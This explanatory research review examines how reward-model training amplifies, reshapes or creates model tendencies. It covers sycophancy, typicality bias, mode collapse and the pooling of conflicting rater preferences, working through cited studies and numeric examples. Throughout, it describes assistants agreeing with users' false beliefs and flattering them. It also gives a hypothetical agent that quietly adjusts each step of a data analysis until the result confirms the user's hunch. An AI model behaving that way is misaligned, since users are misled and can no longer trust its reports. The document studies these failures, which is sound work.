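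Only the product of β and the gap matters. Raters who split 52.5 to 47.5 produce a gap of 0.1, and at β = 80 that takes the rare behaviour to the same 75%. The rates before and after training therefore don't show whether the raters had a strong preference or the developer used a high β.

### When does a rare behaviour count as new?

If the base model gives an answer zero probability, the product is zero whatever the score. Under the formula, reward training therefore never produces an answer the base model could not have given, so in this strict sense nothing it produces is new.

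Counting a behaviour as new only if it was previously impossible is too strict to be useful. Li and Liu point out that language models give some probability, however tiny, to a vast range of word sequences, so almost nothing is impossible for them. They suggest looking instead at a model's "accessible support", meaning what it can produce in practice with a limited amount of sampling, search and training. Training that makes behaviours within this support more reliable is "elicitation", and training that adds behaviours to it is "creation". Some behaviours turn up in ordinary use and some only after many attempts. Others require a series of unlikely steps, so even a large number of attempts may never produce them.

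Researchers still have to choose how many answers to sample. If the base model agrees with the myth 0.1% of the time, a researcher who samples 64 answers has a 6% chance of seeing it agree at least once. With 1,000 answers the chance is 63%, and with 3,000 it is 95%. For the same two models, the researcher with 64 answers would probably report that post-training had created the agreement, while the one with 3,000 would report that it had amplified a rare tendency.

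In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) accepts that finite sampling cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. Qu treats the cut-offs as "reporting parameters", which researchers should fix before post-training and then vary to see whether their conclusions hold. The same advice applies to the definition of an amplified tendency, since whether a base rate is "measurable" depends on how many answers researchers read.

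Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same behaviour. The base model may have had almost no chance of writing this exact exercise programme, yet routinely accepted false premises. The assistant's answer is therefore new only if the behaviour is defined as writing that exact text, rather than as accepting a false premise. Whichever definition researchers use, users would notice if agreement rose from 0.1% to 75%.

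### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the best possible policy, which real training only approximates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cautions that the Bayesian result holds as training converges, but developers often stop before then, so the result only suggests what happens in practice.

One departure comes from sampling, because training can reward a rare answer only if the model happens to give it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues studied this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), using small models trained from scratch on 9 million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the player has to open a chest with a key. The key fails by bad luck one time in five, but in some games the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. If locks change in 5% of games, the player has a better chance of opening the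 chest by switching to the hammer after the key has failed twice.

The researchers controlled how often the training games showed this switch, then trained the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded getting out of the room. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 such decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Its already small probability fell by between a quarter and a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards. Under the formula, the switch should have become more common however rare it was, because it wins more often than trying the key again.

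More training changed the result. With four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level. The training algorithm compares groups of attempts at the same puzzle, and a run had about an even chance of learning the switch when the expected number of groups containing an attempt that switched and won was about 35. The formula assumes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which these runs lacked, but adding a strong penalty raised the number of groups needed by only about half. The models were tiny and the puzzles artificial, so the figure of 35 will not carry over to chatbots, but what a chatbot can learn probably also depends partly on how long the developer trains it.

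The formula also handles each prompt separately, whereas real training changes weights that all prompts share. The puzzles included nine kinds of obstacle. Of 210 runs with a rare switch, 138 learned it for none of the nine, 53 for all of them, and only 19 for some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points.

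Something similar could happen with sycophancy. An assistant rewarded for agreeing with users about diets might start agreeing with them about the brain, even though no rater ever saw a question about the brain. If raters would have liked that agreement too, it seems fair to call the tendency selected. If they would have objected, the increase in agreement comes from how the training generalized, and the tendency is optimization-generated on those prompts.

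Repeated rounds of training also make these tendencies harder to tell apart. If each round starts from the result of the last and penalizes only the distance from that new start, their effects add up. With a gap of 1, three rounds at β = 3 raise a base rate of 0.1% first to 2%, then to 29%, then to 89%. Someone who compared only the last two models would see a fairly common habit becoming more common, and would miss how rare it was in the base model.

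Progress within a run builds up in a similar way, because each success makes the next one more likely. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained without interruption, the model learned the switch in 9 of 10 cases. When they split the same budget into eight fresh starts from the base model, it learned the switch in 3 of 10.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or surface them?

Researchers who train models on mathematics and coding problems disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. The scores usually come from a program that checks the answer, so reward model errors matter less than they do with preference labels.

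To test whether training only surfaces what the base model could already do, researchers give the base model and the trained model the same number of attempts at each problem and count the problems that each solves at least once. If so, the trained model should lead on the first attempt and the base model should catch up as attempts increase. Qu recounts that Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025, with base models recovering many of the same solutions when given enough attempts.

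Later work has also found that reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical experience with reinforcement learning, reports that first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three, so training made the model more reliable but slightly narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

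On the other side, *KARL* (2026) reports that a knowledge agent trained with reinforcement learning did better in its best of two attempts than the base model did in its best of sixteen. But sixteen is a small number of attempts. If the base model finds a solution in 1% of attempts, it has only about a 15% chance of finding it at least once in sixteen.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared models with and without reinforcement learning over as many as 512 attempts. When a model had learned the separate skills a task required but not how to combine them, the version with reinforcement learning was still well ahead at 512 attempts. When earlier training had already included the combined task, the version without reinforcement learning had caught up by 32 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise argues that reinforcement learning combines sub-tasks the base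 model could already solve into reasoning paths it lacked.

Qu's own experiment shows how the number of attempts allowed can determine the conclusion. Qu taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. After the same reinforcement learning, two of the models still solved none, while Google's Gemma solved 48% on the first attempt.

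Gemma had some of this apparently new ability before reinforcement learning. Qu found in the training logs that it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. This success rate was too low to show up on the test problems but evidently high enough for training to work with. Qu concludes that whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities depends on what the base model can already do.

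Surfacing can also involve more than raising the probability of answers a model already tends to give. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to reproduce the gains of reinforcement learning without training, using 120 problems from a mathematics competition. Training had raised a Qwen model's first-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Sampling that favoured outputs already likely under the base model brought no consistent gain. The researchers then let the base model write the answers but replaced its next token (a word or piece of a word) wherever the trained model's first choice differed. Replacing about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

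The result is compatible with the formula, which makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not the base model favoured them. It also shows that saying "the base model could already do it" can be misleading, because the base model wrote 96% of each solution but, on its own, seldom made the few choices that mattered.

Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help create capabilities, since checking a solution is often easier than demonstrating one. They attribute the new capabilities to what accompanies the reward, such as search, tools or contact with an environment, because these change which attempts the model can make. Demonstrations from a stronger source can have the same effect, so knowing the training method is not enough to tell whether it created a capability.

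All these experiments concern abilities, for which good answers are hard to find. Agreeing with a false belief takes no skill, and a base model trained on ordinary conversation has probably seen it often. The base model could almost certainly agree in the brain example, so the useful question is why training favoured agreement. A better candidate for a tendency created by training would be an agent that spends hours on a data analysis and quietly adjusts each step until the result confirms the user's hunch, because that takes a long series of choices that a base model might never make in sequence.

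## How do human preferences strengthen a tendency the base model already has?

The simplest reason for training to favour agreement would be that raters like it. Their choices would then select for agreement and amplify the base model's existing tendency, without any fault in the training process. Researchers have found such a preference in public preference data, but it is weaker and less consistent than the usual explanation of sycophancy suggests.

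### Do raters reward agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained on human feedback. All five adapted their answers to the user. Accuracy on factual questions fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The researchers then examined HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early preference dataset, to find out whether raters had encouraged this behavior.

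"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared for helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred when the other features were equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices on pairs it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

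Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer an answer. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points, but strong optimization magnifies even a small preference.

But users are often right, and an answer that matches a correct belief isn't sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. It uses a language model to judge whether each claim in a user's message is valid, then to rate how far each answer goes along with it. The data came from HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and votes on LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the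 more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The HH-RLHF column suggests that part of the effect Sharma and colleagues found came from raters rewarding agreement with users who were right. LMArena's visitors, however, strongly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that labels which reward agreement for good reasons could still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general.

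Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment limited to false beliefs. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Each prompt had three kinds of answer: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answers as persuasive as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 of them for each misconception and used a reward model to pick the best.

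The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored persuasive agreement with a user's misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers choosing between the agreement and the explained correction tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

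The crowdworkers did not write the prompts, and the researchers did not let them look anything up. When the workers chose agreement, they probably found the argument convincing, so their labels may reflect a lack of knowledge more than a preference for agreement.

### One reward model, opposite effects

Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model made assistants more sycophantic only some of the time, though a consistent increase would be expected if the reward model favored agreement. Sharma and colleagues used it for best-of-N sampling, choosing among up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model. As N rose, the selected answers less often adopted the user's wrong suggestions or repeated the user's mistakes, such as crediting a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath. During its own reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 came to repeat such mistakes more often, and to praise work more often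 because the user liked it.

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that pretraining and demonstrations probably contributed. They add that a reward model which strongly discouraged sycophancy would have trained it out, and this one did not. (It had learned from human labels for helpfulness and AI-generated labels for harmlessness, so its scores were not a pure record of human taste either.)

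The two procedures began from different models and used different prompts, which may explain their opposite effects. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically that a reward model's effect depends on the answers the starting model tends to give.

### When does optimization increase agreement?

The reweighting formula multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, e^(β × score), and then rescales. From this, Shapira and colleagues derive the exact change in how often a model agrees with a false belief:

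change in agreement = covariance of agreement and weight ÷ average weight

The covariance is positive if, among the starting model's own answers to the prompt, agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than corrections. Suppose one model agrees in polished paragraphs and corrects people curtly, while another does the reverse. Training with a reward model that rewards mostly polish would make the first model more sycophantic and the second less.

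If every answer either agrees or corrects, and p is the starting rate of agreement, the formula becomes:

change = p × (1 − p) × (average weight of agreeing answers − average weight of corrections) ÷ average weight

For a starting rate of 20%, a score gap of 1 and β = 1, this gives the same rise to 40% as the earlier calculation with odds.

Shapira and colleagues say that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe from amplification, because p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the model almost never agrees. That holds only under moderate pressure. In the earlier example of a model that agrees in one of every thousand answers, β = 8 gave agreement a weight of almost 3,000, which was enough to raise the rate of agreement to 75%.

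When β is small, the weights are almost proportional to the scores, and only the averages matter:

change ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × mean score gap

The mean score gap for a prompt is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections. If the gap is positive, gentle optimization will increase sycophancy on that prompt.

Strong optimization can do the opposite, because the highest-scoring answers come to dominate. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 99 in 100 corrections score 0 and one exceptionally good correction scores 5. Agreement scores 0.95 higher on average. At β = 0.5, agreement rises from 20% to 27%. At β = 2, it falls below 1%, because the policy gives the exceptional correction almost every time. If a few agreeing answers were exceptionally charming instead, sycophancy could fall under light training and rise under heavy training.

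### From the raters' choices to the score gap

Shapira and colleagues then trace the gap back to the raters. A reward model can learn whether people prefer agreement only from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. To measure rater bias, they compute the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in each mixed pair, then average over all mixed pairs. If data is unlimited and raters' choices follow the rule used to fit the reward model, this average equals the mean score gap.

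The measure averages log-odds, so it can give a different result from a simple count of votes. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so gentle optimization slightly reduces agreement.

Real raters don't follow the rule exactly. They might prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, which no set of scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap still favours agreement if the measured bias is large compared with the reward model's error on mixed pairs. They also construct a four-answer case where the bias is smaller and the best-fitting reward model scores corrections higher, even though the raters lean towards agreement.

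The bias is towards the opinion of whoever is asking, not towards one side of a debate. Raters could favour an answer that calls coffee dangerous when the user already thinks so, and one that calls it harmless when the user thinks that instead. Balancing a dataset between the two opinions would not remove this bias.

Raters might favor agreement out of kindness, or because they share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters who judge answers to their own prompts will produce more sycophantic models, since such raters always share the user's belief. They did not test this, but figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues allow a loose check. LMArena's visitors and Community Alignment's raters both judge answers to their own questions, yet the visitors' preference for agreement was almost six times as strong. The datasets differ in too many other ways to show whether the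 conjecture is right, but the preference evidently depends on more than whether raters wrote the prompt.

### Measuring the gap

Shapira and colleagues tested how common a positive gap is, using factual questions with a user's opinion attached. For example, a question about whether muscle can turn into fat was followed by "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, scored all 128.

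All three reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrections scored higher on average on the other 60–70%, so gentle optimization should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts. The net effect of training depends on the size of the score differences as well as the number of prompts that favor each kind of answer.

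A model told to support the user may write more warmly or hedge less as well as agree more, and the reward models may have been responding to those changes rather than to the agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not control for length or sentiment. In one of their prompt templates, the user also suggests the correct answer. If those prompts contributed to the 30–40%, some of the positive gaps reflect agreement with users who were right.

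Shapira and colleagues say they chose reward models trained on human comparisons, not AI feedback. But their experiment starts with the finished reward models. It didn't have raters choose between the agreeing and correcting answers, so the link between rater bias and the score gap rests on the proof and on indirect evidence such as Sharma and colleagues'.

The researchers did test whether the score gap affects behaviour. They split the prompts by whether the measured gap was positive or negative, then ran best-of-N on answers from a Llama model that had been trained on demonstrations and was not told to agree with or correct the user. As N increased, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one. Gaps measured on staged answers therefore predicted how best-of-N changed ordinary ones. A version of the model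 also trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of the gap.

Shapira and colleagues take their analysis as support for replacing raters with explicit rules or oversight by models, but this might only move the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model grade answers, with instructions to emphasize values such as supportiveness and empathy. They picked these values because emphasizing them tends to make a model judge favour sycophantic answers. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a small Llama model trained with this judge agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge was told to play down the same values.

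### Does optimization only amplify?

Shapira and colleagues write that optimization can amplify these biases but does not create them, so the source must be the learned reward. This is correct in the narrow sense that optimization alone does not favor agreeing with users. If agreeing answers and corrections have the same distribution of scores, the formula leaves agreement at its starting rate however high β is.

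This holds if training reaches the ideal policy for each prompt separately, but the puzzle experiments showed that it often doesn't. Tracing the bias from the reward back to the raters also requires unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can reproduce the raters' choices exactly. Shapira and colleagues list unlimited data and exact optimization among their idealizations.

Even under ideal conditions, we can infer little from the claim about how strong the tendency becomes. At β = 10, a 56–44 split among raters, about the largest effect in the regression by Sharma and colleagues, would raise a model's rate of agreement from 20% to 74%. Optimization would generate much of that strength.

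The raters' preferences do not always determine whether agreement rises or falls. In the example with the exceptional correction, agreement rose at β = 0.5 and fell at β = 2, with the same labels and scores. Someone who saw only the two finished models might conclude that one developer's raters liked flattery and the other's did not, when the developers had only chosen different values of β.

The claim is also about bias in the reward, not about whether the base model already agreed with people. Sycophancy increases only if the starting model sometimes agrees with people and the scores favour agreement. If the starting model's sycophancy came from web text and the scores came from raters, the increase has two human sources, and removing either would prevent it.

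### When raters like what the model already finds likely

Raters' preferences and the patterns in pretraining text could in principle differ on sycophancy. For example, raters might dislike agreement that is common online. Such a difference is less likely with typicality bias, the preference for familiar-sounding text over equally good unusual text, because people and base models both learn what sounds familiar from ordinary writing.

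Post-trained models often give a narrower range of answers than their base models, a change known as mode collapse. Earlier work mostly attributed this to the training algorithm. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes it to the preference data, because raters tend to prefer familiar answers. The paper explains this bias using well-established findings in cognitive psychology, and reports finding it in preference datasets. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), even when two answers are equally correct, raters tend to favour the one to which a base model assigns a higher probability.

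To see what this does in training, suppose that an answer's score has two parts:

score = quality + α × log(base probability)

The number α measures the strength of the typicality bias. At α = 0, raters care only about quality. At α = 0.5, if the base model gives two equally good answers 70% and 30% of the time, raters choose the more familiar one about 60% of the time. Putting this score into the reweighting formula gives:

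new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + αβ) × e^(β × quality)

When the answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises the base probabilities to a power greater than 1, here 1 + αβ. With α = 0.5, the power is 2 at β = 2, which turns the 70–30 split into 84–16, and 6 at β = 10, which turns it into 99–1. (In papers that use β for the strength of the penalty, the power is 1 + α/β.)

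The effect is easier to notice when there are many options. For example, a base model might name one of ten equally good butterflies 19% of the time and each of the others 9% of the time. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 100% raises the most common answer's share to 33%, and using the sixth power raises it to 91%. This can happen even if no rater has a favourite butterfly, as long as raters slightly prefer the one that comes to mind first.

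Typicality bias can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. If the base model has one standard way of accepting the brain myth, used 20% of the time, and one standard correction, used 80% of the time, power 2 cuts agreement to 6%. But the formula applies to individual answers rather than opinions, so variety in wording also matters. If the 80% is split across 16 corrections at 5% each, power 2 raises agreement from 20% to 50%, and power 6 raises it to more than 99%. A minority view with a stock phrasing can therefore become more common than a majority view that people express in many ways.

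The origin of the tendency is unusually hard to identify because raters reward answers roughly in line with the probabilities the base model already assigns them. Their labels look much like an instruction to do more of what the base model already did. More labels would not help, because a reward model that captured the raters' preferences perfectly would capture this one too.

The formula is a simplification that works best for short answers, because an answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. If two 200-token stories differ by 0.4 per token, they differ by 80 in total, and even an α of 0.05 would have raters choose the more predictable story 98% of the time. No real rater is that consistent, so for long texts the bias must depend on something like average familiarity.

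If typicality bias acted alone, the base model's most likely answer would remain the most likely after training when quality is equal, because raising probabilities to a power exaggerates their differences without changing their order. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) compares base models with their chat versions and reports that the most likely token was the same in 48% of cases. The chat models were usually far more certain, which fits the formula, but often about a different answer. Demonstrations, or real differences in quality, must have changed which answer was most likely.

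### Is narrowing inevitable?

Some of the lost variety is still in the model. *Verbalized Sampling* describes a way to recover it by asking the model for several answers, with a probability for each, instead of one. A later paper, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), compares base and post-trained models and traces the narrowed sampling to post-training. As its title suggests, a model can describe how varied people's answers are without reproducing that variety when it answers repeatedly.

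Training can also restore variety. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two answers to the same prompt match, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's. If people split 70–30 between two answers and a model splits 99–1, the ratio is about 1.7. On questions from three large social surveys, three of four post-trained models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough training on real survey responses, all four were close to 1.

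On programming problems, the same four models began with ratios between 0.74 and 1.64, so at least one wrote more varied programs than people did. Training on human solutions moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. Skobelev and colleagues show that models can err in either direction because systematic error can make them too repetitive or too varied. Random error from limited data makes a model repeat itself more on average, but systematic error can outweigh it.

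These results do not contradict the typicality account, because the models were learning to imitate human answers, without preference labels. Skobelev and colleagues say that the effects of preference training persist no matter how much preference data there is. Their work does rule out the idea that post-training must narrow a model regardless of the data the developer uses.

Timing is a more direct problem for the typicality account. If raters' taste for the familiar causes the narrowing, most of the narrowing should appear when preference labels are introduced in training. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each stage of training in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*. At each stage, they had the model write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts and used the other family's base model to measure how predictable the stories were.

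Training on demonstrations made OLMo-2's stories 9.2% less surprising per token and Zephyr's 24.9% less. After direct preference optimization, the reductions were 7.0% and 24.0%, so the preference stage added nothing on this measure. Vo and colleagues' counts of dominant answers in Olmo 3 also rose most at the demonstration stage, but they kept rising afterwards. Preference training had a larger effect on a second measure, for which Nik Khah and Bahreini compared how familiar the stories were to each family's finished model and to its base model. On that measure, the stories became more typical of the family at both stages.

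The researchers also tested whether post-training made the models prefer predictable writing. They gave each model pairs of stories by the other family and recorded how likely it was to pick each story as the better one. If post-training had this effect, the later versions should have favoured the more predictable story more strongly than the base versions did. According to the best estimates, that preference did not grow by even one percentage point in any trained model. But the test used only ten prompts, so the data could not rule out growth of up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

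Post-training therefore changed what these models wrote much more clearly than it changed which text they rated higher. The formula allows for this because it describes which answers a model gives, not how it would rate them. A developer therefore cannot check for typicality bias by asking the finished model to rate answers. OLMo-2's base version already rated the more predictable story slightly higher, by two or three points per pair on average, before any training on preference labels. If a developer used that model in place of human raters, the labels would contain a small typicality bias from pretraining.

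## Can training on human preferences produce a tendency that no rater has?

With typicality bias, the model learns a preference that raters have. Often the connection is looser, and the part of the result that comes from people varies. Training can push a mild preference to an extreme, or merge conflicting preferences into a choice that few people would make themselves. The reward model can also attribute raters' choices to the wrong feature. In some experiments, a model changed substantially even though its rewards were random.

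### How 60% becomes 98%

If 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, a reward model that fits these choices exactly scores A about 0.41 higher. If the base model gives each answer half the time, then according to the reweighting formula, the trained model gives A 60% of the time at β = 1, 77% at β = 3 and 98% at β = 10, so only the direction of the change still comes from the raters.

Whether any rater shares the resulting tendency depends on how individual raters' choices produce the 60%. If 60 raters would always choose A and the other 40 would always choose B, the model at β = 10 behaves much like one of the 60 and no longer reflects the preferences of the 40. But if every rater chooses A six times in ten, no rater is nearly as consistent as the model. We can tell these cases apart from the labels only if the same people judge the same pair more than once.

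*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from an even closer split of 51 to 49. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for this kind of training. The penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps training from eliminating the 49% preference, but it also carries over the starting model's tendencies. At β = 1, the trained model's odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the starting model's odds, so it reproduces a 60–40 split only if the starting model gave both answers equally often. If the starting model gave A 80% of the time, the trained model gives it 86% of the time. If the starting model gave A only 20% of the time, the trained model gives it 27% of the time, and the answer most raters prefer remains the rarer one.

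This happens even if the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. Xiao and colleagues show that other common ways of measuring the distance from the starting model don't remove the problem. Stopping training early reduces it but can't eliminate it, because the policy that training aims for is itself biased.

"On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF" calls the extreme version "preference collapse", in which the model all but ignores minority preferences. This extreme case comes from a lopsided starting model, although the name suggests that optimization suppresses the minority, as it does at β = 10. If the model gives A 99% of the time and only 40 in 100 raters prefer A, training at β = 1 lowers the rate only to 98.5%, so the tendency is inherited. Lowering β would make it slightly worse, but would help a model that training had moved from 50%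 to 98%.

Xiao and colleagues checked how lopsided real models are by drawing two answers to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. In both models they tested, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one answer was often vastly more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length explains part of this, since each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by another number below 1. Two corrections of the brain myth could therefore look as lopsided as a correction and an endorsement, just because one is longer. The measurement shows that starting models favour particular texts, but not that they favour particular opinions.

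Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety. The ideal policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to e^score, and a 60–40 split among raters becomes a 60–40 split in the model's answers, regardless of the starting model. In its pure form the method failed badly on OPT-1.3B, producing text with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of about 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard training. Most possible strings of words are nonsense, and without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, nothing stopped the policy from producing them.

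A revised method applies the bonus only to answers that the starting model finds reasonably likely. It lowered the mismatch between the policy and the reward model from 2.23 under standard training to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. Zero is a perfect match, so much of the mismatch remained. The measure also compares the policy only with the reward model, so a policy could score zero while copying every mistake the reward model makes about people's preferences.

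Matching the split in raters' preferences isn't always the right aim. It makes sense for drink recommendations, where tastes differ. But if 60% of raters prefer the correction of the brain myth and 40% prefer the exercises, few developers would want an assistant that endorses the myth 40% of the time.

### A winner that nobody ranked first

Exaggeration preserves the direction of the majority's preference, but when a developer pools labels from raters who disagree, the most rewarded answer can be one that no rater likes best.

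*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater was, what the developer asked them to judge, or a lapse of attention. The reward model has to give each answer one score, so it must combine the contexts. The paper proves that the standard fitting rule ranks answers by their Borda count, which comes from a voting system. An answer's Borda count is the probability that it beats another candidate, averaged over all the candidates.

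In one example, raters rank four answers to the brain question: one offers the exercises, one hedges by saying scientists are still debating the matter, one dodges the question, and one corrects the myth. Half the raters rank them in that order, from best to worst. The other half rank the correction first, then the hedge, then the dodge, and the exercises last. The table shows how often the answer in each row beats the answer in each column.

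| | Exercises | Hedge | Dodge | Correction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hedge | 0.5 | – | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Dodge | 0.5 | 0.0 | – | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Correction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 1.5 |

The hedge gets the highest score, although it is no rater's favourite. With unlimited labels, the fitted reward model scores it about 0.53 above both the exercises and the correction, which implies that 63% of raters prefer it in each comparison, when in fact they split evenly. The error remains because no single set of scores can represent two opposite rankings. If the base model gives the four answers equally often, the trained model hedges 40% of the time at β = 1 and 99% at β = 10.

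The hedge wins only because the candidates include the dodge, which every rater ranks below it. Without the dodge, the other three answers tie, even though everyone ranks the hedge second and one could defend it as a compromise. The reward therefore depends on which answers the developer showed the raters, including bad ones that nobody would choose.

Pooling can also overrule a clear majority. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the exercises to a kind correction and the kind correction to a curt one, while the other 40% rank the kind correction first, the curt one second and the exercises last. The exercises beat each correction 60% of the time, so their win rates sum to 1.2. The kind correction beats the exercises 40% of the time and the curt correction every time, for a sum of 1.4. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count,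 which can pass over an option that beats every rival head to head. Here, that failure makes the assistant more truthful than most of its raters wanted.

Labels also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. A few users badly need that information. If 80 users would each lose one unit of benefit from seeing it and 20 would each gain ten, mentioning the grant does more good than harm, but four in five labels go against it. Most raters do share the resulting tendency to leave the grant out, but nobody chose the rule that a mild annoyance should count as much as a pressing need. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit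 from comparisons alone, so a better algorithm won't solve this without different data.

They found a real case of hidden context in HH-RLHF, where raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels, and one on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. For each prompt, each model scored a safe answer and a harmful one.

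| Labels used for training | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Judging by the harmlessness labels, raters who were thinking about harm would hardly ever have favoured the harmful answers. The pooled reward model scores those answers higher a quarter of the time, because raters who were asked about helpfulness favoured answers that did what the user asked. The model was trained on both sets of labels as if they answered the same question.

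As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range indicates that the labels conflict. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range penalizes answers that some labels count heavily against. In one version, this cut the preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness unchanged at 66.2%. Predicting the range did not help by itself, since the 32.1% rate was worse than the ordinary pooled model's. The gain came from the developer's decision to be cautious where labels conflict.

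The theorem assumes unlimited labels, an equal chance of comparing any pair of candidates, and a score for each answer that doesn't depend on the scores of similar answers. Real training meets none of these conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also reports Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endlessly many answers and changes as developers collect more data. So the Borda count is a guide to what pooling tends to do, and the 99% hedge is a worked example that nobody has observed in a chatbot.

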